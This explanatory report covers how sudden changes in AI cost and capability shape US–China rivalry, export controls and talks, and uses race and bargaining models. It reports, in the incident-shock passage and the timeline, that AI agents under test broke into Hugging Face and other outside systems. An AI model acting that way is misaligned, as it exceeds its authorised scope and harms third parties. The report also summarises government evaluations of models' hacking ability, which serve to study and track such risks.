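# How sudden changes in AI capability or cost affect competition and cooperation between states

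## What counts as a shock, and what governments can do in response

A few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Both countries' governments regard these models as a source of economic and military strength, and base policy on assumptions about what a frontier model costs to build, what it can do and how far one country trails the other. Occasionally an event shows that one of these assumptions was wrong, and share prices fall, officials rewrite chip export rules, or the two governments open talks.

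A *shock* here means a development that abruptly changes what governments believe about the cost, capability or danger of AI. A sudden change in belief can affect policy in much the same way whether the technology advanced quickly or improved gradually for two years while ministers were not paying attention.

The clearest example of a shock is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that conventional wisdom until then held that American firms had a decisive advantage because they could pay for enormous amounts of computing. R1 came close to the best American models at what looked like a fraction of the cost. A week later, shares of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, fell 17 percent in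 a day.

Hardly anyone outside DeepSeek could say how much had changed. Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, collected the views of fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. One of them, Rush Doshi, described two camps. The "downplayers" suspected that DeepSeek had a hidden supply of advanced chips. The "hypers" thought it had got round American chip restrictions, learnt to manage with less computing power, or both. The camps drew opposite lessons about the restrictions, and the market had moved before either could prove its case.

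### Cost, capability and incident shocks

R1 was a *cost shock*, meaning that a known level of capability turned out to be much cheaper to build or use than people had believed. OpenAI had already shown with its model o1 that a machine could reason its way through hard problems. In January 2025, people learned that a company with limited access to the best chips could do something similar. A cost shock therefore mostly affects the *lead*, which is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability.

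A *capability shock* occurs when a system can do something important that no earlier system could. On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model can surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in a video program that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic was describing its own model, but the evidence went beyond test scores, since the maintainers of both programs accepted the reports and fixed the flaws.

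An *incident shock* comes from an accident or attack that reveals a danger. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves), the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. People already knew that models could hack, but they had less reason to expect that models under test would hack a real company.

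Some episodes involve more than one kind of shock. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 at prices well below those of the premium American models it challenged, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). That makes it a cost shock, but the analysts in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) also took it as evidence that Chinese developers were closer to the frontier than Americans had supposed. However, one analyst told MarketWatch, in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, that an OpenAI model was still better and cheaper. If he was right, K3 mainly changed opinion about the market.

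### Why steady progress still surprises

Even regular improvement can produce large surprises when it compounds. McGuire, Duffy and colleagues report in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that Claude Opus 4.5, a model released in November 2025, could complete software tasks that take a human expert nearly five hours, with 50 percent reliability. Two years earlier the figure was two minutes, so it grew roughly 150-fold, or a little over seven doublings in 24 months. Two data points cannot show whether this growth was steady, but even if it was, an official relying on a year-old briefing would have had a figure about twelve times too low.

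Developers add to this by training and testing a model for months and then announcing it on a single day. Many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so some private firms knew in March what most governments probably learnt from a press release in April. Announcements also cluster around particular dates. Three other Chinese developers announced models at about the same time as R1, shortly before the Lunar New Year of 2025, and Moonshot launched K3 the day before Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CSIS thought the Chinese government had probably orchestrated the January 2025 releases, but it gave no evidence, and companies wanting to release before the holiday would explain the timing just as well.

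Secrecy also makes China's progress hard to judge. Adam Segal, writing with McGuire and colleagues, noted that Chinese firms have good reason to publicise a strong language model. Chinese chip makers, by contrast, face political pressure at home to show results and scrutiny from foreigners who want to hold them back, so they may overstate or understate their progress. How widely Chinese companies and the Chinese army use AI is even harder to measure. Outsiders therefore see a finished model on launch day but very little of the hardware behind it, which is what the downplayers and the hypers were arguing about.

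Governments also differ in how much they know about AI developments. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, a later model, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute tested its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The statement mentions no other government. A *dependent state*, one that relies on frontier models developed in another country, will often learn about a new model when the public does. Knowledge also varies within a single government. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was helping the country's 11 largest banks to patch their software and expected Google and OpenAI to make "step function" gains like that of Mythos, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. But when asked about approvals for the sale of Nvidia's H200 chip,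 which the Commerce Department handled, he had no knowledge of them.

### Training, running and copying a model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). During *training*, computers process huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the weights to improve the model's output. *Running* the model, also called inference, means using the finished weights to answer a request. Both require computing power, or *compute*, most of which comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once.

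A developer pays to train a model before it has any customers, then pays to run the model each time a customer uses it. CSIS pointed out that R1 had cut the cost of training, but that answering users' requests still took a great deal of compute. It said tighter limits on chips could therefore keep Chinese firms from offering their services worldwide, even if they could build good models. Moonshot soon had this problem. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

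*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and it rises as methods improve. Sebastian Elbaum, another of the fellows Froman consulted, traced R1's low cost partly to engineers who programmed their chips at a very low level to get around slow data connections. He also pointed to a form of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that needed no human intervention. Customs officers can't stop better methods the way they can stop chips, especially when the inventors have published them.

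Most American developers keep their best models closed, holding the weights on their own servers and selling access over the internet. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek published R1's weights, and Moonshot promised to publish K3's within days of launch. Other developers can build on such models, as the American company Cursor did when it trained its coding model Composer 2 on top of one of Moonshot's earlier Kimi models, according to MarketWatch. Rivals can also learn from a closed model through *distillation*, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Michael Horowitz, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, believed that DeepSeek had drawn on the outputs of closed models such as OpenAI's, and concluded that being first might bring only a limited advantage.

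An *export control* is a legal rule that requires a licence before a good, software or technology goes to a foreign country or person. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs the system for items with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The controls can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own office, the law treats that as a "deemed export". The department can also impose a licence requirement without publishing a general rule, by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter that lists the transactions that now need a licence. It has sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China and does not make them public, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls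 Directive”*.

Export-control law applies less clearly to AI models than to chips. A model's weights are a file, which a company can plainly export, but a user in Paris can query the model without the weights leaving the server. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department concluded that using software remotely is not an export if the underlying technology is not transferred. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department departed from this position in June 2026, when it required a licence for foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

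### The levers and who holds them

After a shock, a government can restrict chips and models, spend money, encourage or limit the release of models, and negotiate with its rivals. It has far more control over some of these than others.

Chips give governments their firmest lever, because the manufacturer may lobby but still needs a licence to export. In November 2026 the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was the most advanced that Chinese buyers could obtain under licence, as Bessent confirmed in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week the Commerce Department tightened the rules again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Such controls work slowly, and only for a state whose companies, or whose allies' companies, make something the rival cannot easily replace. Horowitz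 concluded in 2025 that export controls "generally just buy you time".

Companies and governments share control over models and dispute where each side's authority ends. In April 2026, Anthropic chose to limit Mythos Preview to its launch partners and some 40 other organisations. In June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to restrict access, then withdrew the order at the end of the month, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Officials can also ask a company to limit access without ordering it to. Mayer Brown describes another developer that gave its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

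A company's decision to publish a model's weights is close to final, because nobody can recall the copies. A government can reward publication (CSIS suggested tax credits for investment in open-source AI) or try to forbid it in advance. When the June order arrived, Anthropic was able to switch off its closed models for every customer. Moonshot could not do that with a model that other people were running on their own machines.

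Most of the money spent on AI in the United States is private. McGuire put American cloud companies' projected spending on AI infrastructure at $600 billion for 2026, twice the 2024 level, while Congress had approved billions for the Pentagon's AI projects. When companies spend this much more than the government, the government acts mainly by buying from them or by making it easier for them to build.

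Only governments can commit a state to an agreement, but AI companies know far more than diplomats about what their models can do and what has gone wrong in testing. The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold official talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported, and in September they added a channel for reporting incidents. Each government can use that channel to share only what it has learnt from its own developers.

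### The main episodes

| Date | Episode | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Cost shock |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits access to selected organisations | Capability shock |
| 12 June 2026 | The US Commerce Department restricts foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (withdrawn 30 June) | Response: restricting models |
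| 16 July 2026 | Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 | Cost shock, with news about the lead |
| From July 2026 | OpenAI and later other developers disclose that AI agents broke into outside systems during tests | Incident shock |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Washington; their governments agree on a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel | Response: negotiation |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agree that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | Response: negotiation |

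In September the White House announced that the American and Chinese leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Researchers normally reserve that term for AI far beyond human ability, but in American official documents it now means AI of any kind. *Urgent* (2026), a report of the same agreement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

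Six of the seven episodes fall within eight months, so it is hard to tell what caused each response. The September agreement followed Mythos, K3 and the first break-ins, and any of them might have prompted it. The order of events does rule out a few explanations. In May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, Washington and Beijing had agreed to talk about AI, so the break-in cannot have started the talks, though it may have sped up the incident channel.

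## How large a shock really is: costs, trends and measured gaps

Much of the alarm over R1 came from a training cost figure of about $5.6 million. That figure is for V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek released in December 2024 and then trained further to make R1. DeepSeek had published the calculation, so anyone could have checked what the figure covered.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

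The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) measures training in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
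| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated that its cost figure for V3 covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and test runs. The table also omits salaries and the purchase of chips. DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, so the $2 per GPU-hour is an estimate of what renting them would have cost. Pre-training took less than two months. Renting the cluster for a whole year at the same price would cost about $36 million, which is closer to what a company would spend if it also ran experiments between large training runs. DeepSeek also improved V3's reasoning by distilling a model from the R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU-hours listed for post-training presumably exclude the cost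 of building that model.

DeepSeek published the cost of R1's own training in a September 2025 *Nature* paper. The reinforcement learning and related steps took about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rate. Adding V3's training cost brings the total to roughly $5.9 million, which again covers only chip time.

The original figure could still be accurate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that training V3 took about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. The estimate uses ordinary scaling formulas, which predict training compute from a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture-of-experts. This saves a great deal of computation and is consistent with the known rules about what training requires. Anyone can confirm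 the model's size because the weights are public, but the amount of training text is DeepSeek's own figure. The match also doesn't rule out that DeepSeek used a large stock of chips for other experiments, which was part of what the "downplayers" suspected.

Training V3 again would cost roughly $5.6 million for someone who already knew exactly how. A government estimating how many rivals could build such a model from nothing should use a much higher number. But $5.6 million is the right figure to compare with the long-run trend in training costs, because researchers also estimate that trend from final training runs.

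### The trend before DeepSeek

Costs had been falling quickly for years before R1. The most useful estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 models on one scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests). They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the difficulty of the test, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. They then related each model's capability, C, to the compute used to train it, F:

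C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b rises as methods improve. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta used the same recipe at different sizes, so differences in capability came from compute rather than better methods. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore shrinks each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

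That estimate is uncertain, mostly because of k. Two of the Llama families imply gains of four- or fivefold a year, but the third implies twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate of about threefold a year, and adds that hardware improvements let each dollar buy about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before.

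If training costs fall sixfold a year, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $17 million next year and $2.8 million the year after. At the older threefold rate, the cost would still fall to $11 million in two years.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and the chip industry, gave DeepSeek's V3 a score of 94.1 on a composite of several tests, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier. Under the sixfold trend, costs fall by a factor of slightly less than three in seven months. V3 was therefore cheaper than the trend only if GPT-4o's final training run cost more than about $16 million, and OpenAI has not published that figure. If the run cost $50 million, for example, V3 cost about a third of what the trend implied. That would be fine engineering, but the difference would be well within the trend's uncertainty.

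Anyone following these trends should have expected a cheap model that matched GPT-4o around the end of 2024, but could not have predicted from them that it would come from Hangzhou.

It also takes time to tell a real jump from steady progress. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. Under realistic conditions, it detected a sudden doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but when the simulated progress did not accelerate, it raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. On the real data, they found that frontier progress had nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, nine months before R1. Investors repriced Nvidia in one week, much faster than anyone could have established whether R1 marked a break.

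### Why cheaper training does not close the gap by itself

Better methods help both the follower and the leader. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of falling training costs. The "access effect" is that more developers can afford to reach a given capability. The "performance effect" is that every developer, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money.

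Suppose the leader spends $100 million on a training run, the follower spends $10 million, and methods become six times more efficient over a year. With the same budgets, the follower can now build a model that would have cost $60 million a year ago, and the leader can build one that would have cost $600 million. More developers can afford last year's model, but the leader is still ahead by a factor of ten.

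In practice, leaders keep increasing their spending. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the cost of frontier training grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capabilities rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that better methods alone would account for about 0.3 of those units. The cost of training a model as capable as last year's frontier model therefore falls steeply, while the cost of training a new frontier model rises. News coverage of R1 was mostly about the falling cost.

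The same reasoning gives a rough formula for the lead. Let the follower have r times less compute than the leader, and let efficiency grow by a factor g each year. After t years, the follower's chips do the work of g^t times as many of today's. They match what the leader can do now when g^t = r, so

t = ln(r) / ln(g)

With r = 10 and g = 6, this is 2.30 divided by 1.79, or about 1.3 years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Cost of a $100 million capability two years later | Time for a follower with a tenth of the compute |
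|---|---|---|
| 3 | $11 million | 2.1 years |
| 6 | $2.8 million | 1.3 years |
| 9 | $1.2 million | 1.0 years |

The 15-month estimate assumes that the follower learns of every improvement at once, that its compute stays constant, and that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Ho and colleagues also made the last assumption and did not have the data to test it. If leaders keep their methods secret for six months, the follower needs six months longer. If the follower keeps its budget constant but buys hardware that improves 1.3-fold a year, the time falls from 15 months to about 13. Distillation could cut it much further.

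The formula gives the time to reach the leader's *present* level, but the leader will have advanced further by then. If the follower's budget stayed flat while the leader's grew at the rate Woodward and Rogoyski give, the lead would lengthen by roughly five to eight months each year. The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much chip restrictions can do. Halving a follower's compute adds less than five months to the lead if yearly gains are sixfold and nearly eight months if they are threefold, which is one reason people who agree about the chips still disagree about whether the controls are worthwhile.

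### What Kimi K3 could do under test

By the summer of 2026, the debate about Chinese models had shifted from their cost to their capability. Moonshot's K3 cost less than the premium American models and, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), was 95 days behind them on a general capability index when its weights were released. Two governments had already tested its hacking ability.

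UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, appeared on 23 July, a week after K3's launch. In its first test, ExploitBench, a model must turn known flaws into working attacks. The test uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which had been the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June. But K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target's machine. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

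The second test, called The Last Ones, was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two most capable closed models.

The testers noted some large caveats. K3's overall hacking score rests on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than the other models'. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contained a route that its designers had deliberately included. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards to find out the most those models could do.

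Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers normally get the American models with safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks, so a criminal may find it more useful than the American models even though it is less capable at hacking.

A model also doesn't have to be at the frontier to be dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the one complete run that the ability to break into a weakly defended network without human help is no longer limited to a few closed models. In October 2026 another open model, GLM-5.3, produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI. It built the attacks from security fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

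The price advantage of open models depends heavily on which models are compared. A January 2025 analysis in the same collection found that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. In October 2026 Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that this was half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Other open models were still far cheaper to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British institute alone, found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per hacking task at list prices, compared with $12.50 for Anthropic's older Opus 4.5, counting only tasks that both models solved every time.

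### How far behind the followers are

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight and most of the leading American ones are closed, so researchers often use the lag between open and closed models to estimate the American lead over China. Raschka takes an open model's score and finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 93 days behind. Studies using other tests have reached different answers, including Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, and *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that drew on 17 benchmarks.

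| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, average | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, several tests combined | 6–7 months |
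| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, best open model | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of test. Open models do worse on hacking than on general indexes, and worse on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI gave its long attacks less weight because it had fewer of them, and because it could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or only the ability to stick to a long plan. The difference between public and private benchmarks is the most worrying for anyone who relies on published scores. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident, and if followers do this more than leaders, public tests understate how far behind they are. The private figure of eight to ten months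 would then be closer to the truth, though it rests on only eight benchmarks.

Timing explains another part. Barry measured GLM-5.3 in mid-October, before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. By Raschka's method, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day its weights were published. The other 29 days are the time that had passed by 3 December, because an open model falls one day further behind each day until a better one replaces it. Customers had been able to use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's service since 23 October, so counting from that date would cut the lag at launch to 52 days.

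Even two indexes from the same firm can show different gaps between the same models. Artificial Analysis, which scores AI models, publishes the Progress Index that Raschka used and a general Intelligence Index, which it revises as tests change. Willison reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index in October, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but the two models are level on the Progress Index.

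These figures leave out models that companies have built but not released. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview for weeks before the public heard of it. The true American lead is therefore probably longer than the lag in the table. The gap between open and closed models also differs from the gap between China and the United States, because China leads in open-weight models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, nearly three months further back than China's K3.1 Pro.

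Raschka's series also makes R1 look less exceptional. R1 was 130 days behind the frontier when it came out, counting from OpenAI's release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been only 71 days behind in July 2024, and hardly any government treated that as an emergency, but Llama was American and nobody thought it had been cheap. The LessWrong post instead shows the gap at its smallest around the time of R1. In both sources, open models had already come within months of the frontier by January 2025, so Washington was surprised mostly by which country had done it and at what cost.

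These lags are much shorter than the 15 months that the formula gives for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. The formula gives the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level, whereas the measured lags give the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. If the leader's compute has been growing two- to three-and-a-half-fold a year, on top of a sixfold annual gain from better methods, a tenfold disadvantage in compute would appear as a measured lag of only nine to eleven months. A lag of four months would fit a follower with between a third and a half of the leader's compute. Chinese developers may have had that much for their largest training runs, or they may have had less and made up the difference through distillation, better engineering or tuning to the tests. The lags alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

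The lag also gives officials worried about hacking a period of warning. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before anyone can download something similar. By its measurements, that time had shrunk from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven months. In July 2026 the institute would not predict whether open models would repeat the sudden gains of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It had an answer by 8 December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model had matched Anthropic's June release on three new simulated networks. The weights of K3.1 Pro had become public a month earlier, about five months after the release of Mythos 5.

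## How a shock changes the incentives of rival states

A government that thought its rival was two years behind, then learns the gap is only a few months, can speed up, try to hold the rival back or offer it a deal. Theorists have studied this choice with simple mathematical models, some written for AI and others borrowed from the study of war. The models leave out most of what happens in Washington and Beijing, but they show what a government would have to believe for each response to make sense.

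### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A less capable team can therefore beat a more capable one by taking fewer precautions.

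A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so when µ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety.

For each of three states of knowledge, Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. With µ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

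| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As expected, more teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities can also increase the danger. Two bitter enemies who know nothing about either side's capability take every precaution, but if they can see each other's capability, the race ends in disaster 42 percent of the time.

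There are exceptions. When skill matters little (low µ) and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's strength than for each to know only its own. Adding teams can also lower the risk if each team knows only its own strength and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 4 and enmity e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats four others.

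A release like R1 matters most when everyone's capability is known. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap G and chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just under s − G, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where 1 − e is the value it places on a safe win by the leader and its own win is worth 1. The second team therefore doesn't try to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − G, which means s is no more than G/e. So the leader takes precautions only up to G/e.

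Suppose the leader thought the gap was 1 and then learns from a rival's release that it is 0.4. If enmity is e = 1, the leader's safety falls from 1 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 60 percent. At e = 0.5, the same news leaves safety at 0.8 and the chance of disaster at 20 percent. Discovering that a rival is close is therefore much more dangerous between enemies than between ordinary competitors. Conversely, a leader who finds that its rival is further behind than it feared can be more careful. A low-cost release may also bring new teams into the competition.

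In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race ends when one team wins, and nothing that happens afterwards counts. Real developers have released one frontier AI system after another without ending the contest. Treating each country as a single team also ignores competition among American companies, which race each other as well as China. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, which would describe a government that preferred a disaster to its rival's victory.

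### Why a stronger rival cannot promise restraint

The race model does not allow for a deal between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fail to reach one, given that war destroys things both sides could have shared. He gave two main answers. States have private information about their strength and a motive to misrepresent it. They may also face a *commitment problem*, in which they cannot strike a deal because one of them will later be strong enough to break it.

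Suppose two states share something worth 1 each year, and one of them is in decline. If the declining state starts a conflict now, it wins with probability p and keeps everything from then on. If it waits a year, its chance of winning falls to p − D. Conflict costs it c each year, and it values a gain a year away at d times the same gain today. In the case of AI, the conflict could be a war, an embargo or a sabotage campaign.

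Fighting now is worth

(p − c) / (1 − d)

The rising state would like to buy peace. The most it can offer today is everything, which is worth 1. From next year it will be stronger, and it will offer only what the declining state could then get by fighting, p − D − c a year. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + d(p − D − c) / (1 − d)

Multiplying both by 1 − d and rearranging shows that fighting is better, and no deal holds, when

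dD > (1 − d)(1 − p + c)

Fearon wrote the condition in terms of the rising state's chances and a one-off cost of war, but it is the same result.

If p = 0.6 and c = 0.1, the critical value of D is 0.5 when d = 0.5, but only about 0.056 when d = 0.9. The more patient state would therefore fight to avoid a drop of about six percentage points in its chance of winning. Patience makes fighting more attractive because the rising state's generous offer lasts only one year, while the bad terms that follow last for ever. The impatient state would never gain by fighting, because a drop of 0.5 reduces its later share to zero, the lowest it can go, and at that point fighting and waiting are equally good.

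A declining state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept when it is weaker, rather than an attack. German leaders had this fear as they watched Russia arm before 1914. The two states understand each other. The rising state may honestly want to promise moderation, but both know that it would have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over strategic territory. Bargaining fails when the shift in power in one period, D, exceeds what the two sides gain by avoiding war. In one version, the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps that gain. If war destroys a fraction f of what is at stake and both states are very patient, fighting is then worthwhile only when D exceeds f/(1 − f). D must exceed 0.25 if war destroys a fifth of the stakes,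 and it would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, if war destroys half. The commitment problem is therefore a poor explanation of why a state would start a nuclear war over AI, but a better one of why it might use less destructive weapons such as embargoes or hacking.

These results assume that each state acts as a single decision-maker, that both agree on p and D, that they can divide what they are disputing, and that nobody can enforce a contract between them. The most important assumption is that winning settles the dispute for good, which it rarely would with AI. For example, the previous section's formula suggests that halving a rival's compute delays it by about five to eight months.

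Suppose instead that winning holds the rival back for only five periods, after which the balance shifts anyway. With d = 0.9, the critical D rises from 0.056 to 0.16. If the effect lasts only two periods, no drop is large enough to justify fighting. A government that sees export controls only as a way to delay China has much less reason to escalate than one that expects them to keep China behind permanently.

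The size of D is also hard to estimate. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, draws on interviews with senior national security figures, none of whom was confident of predicting the outcome. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thought AI's military impact would depend mainly on how well militaries absorbed it, which suggests that a new model changes little in its first year. But the paper also considers a case in which AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 there would have been a century's worth of progress, and the submarines that guarantee nuclear retaliation might no longer be able to hide, which would make D very large.

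*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the approach of superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant danger of pre-emptive war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful, partly because politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They report that Fearon himself expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even from very advanced AI. They would worry more if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan, where much of the world's supply of advanced chips is made.

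Under the same theory, a rising state can sometimes avoid a fight by giving up part of its new strength, as European powers once did when they compensated each other with territory. A government could do this with chips, because it can hand them over or leave them unused and other states can count how many, but it can't hand back a better training method.

### The security dilemma

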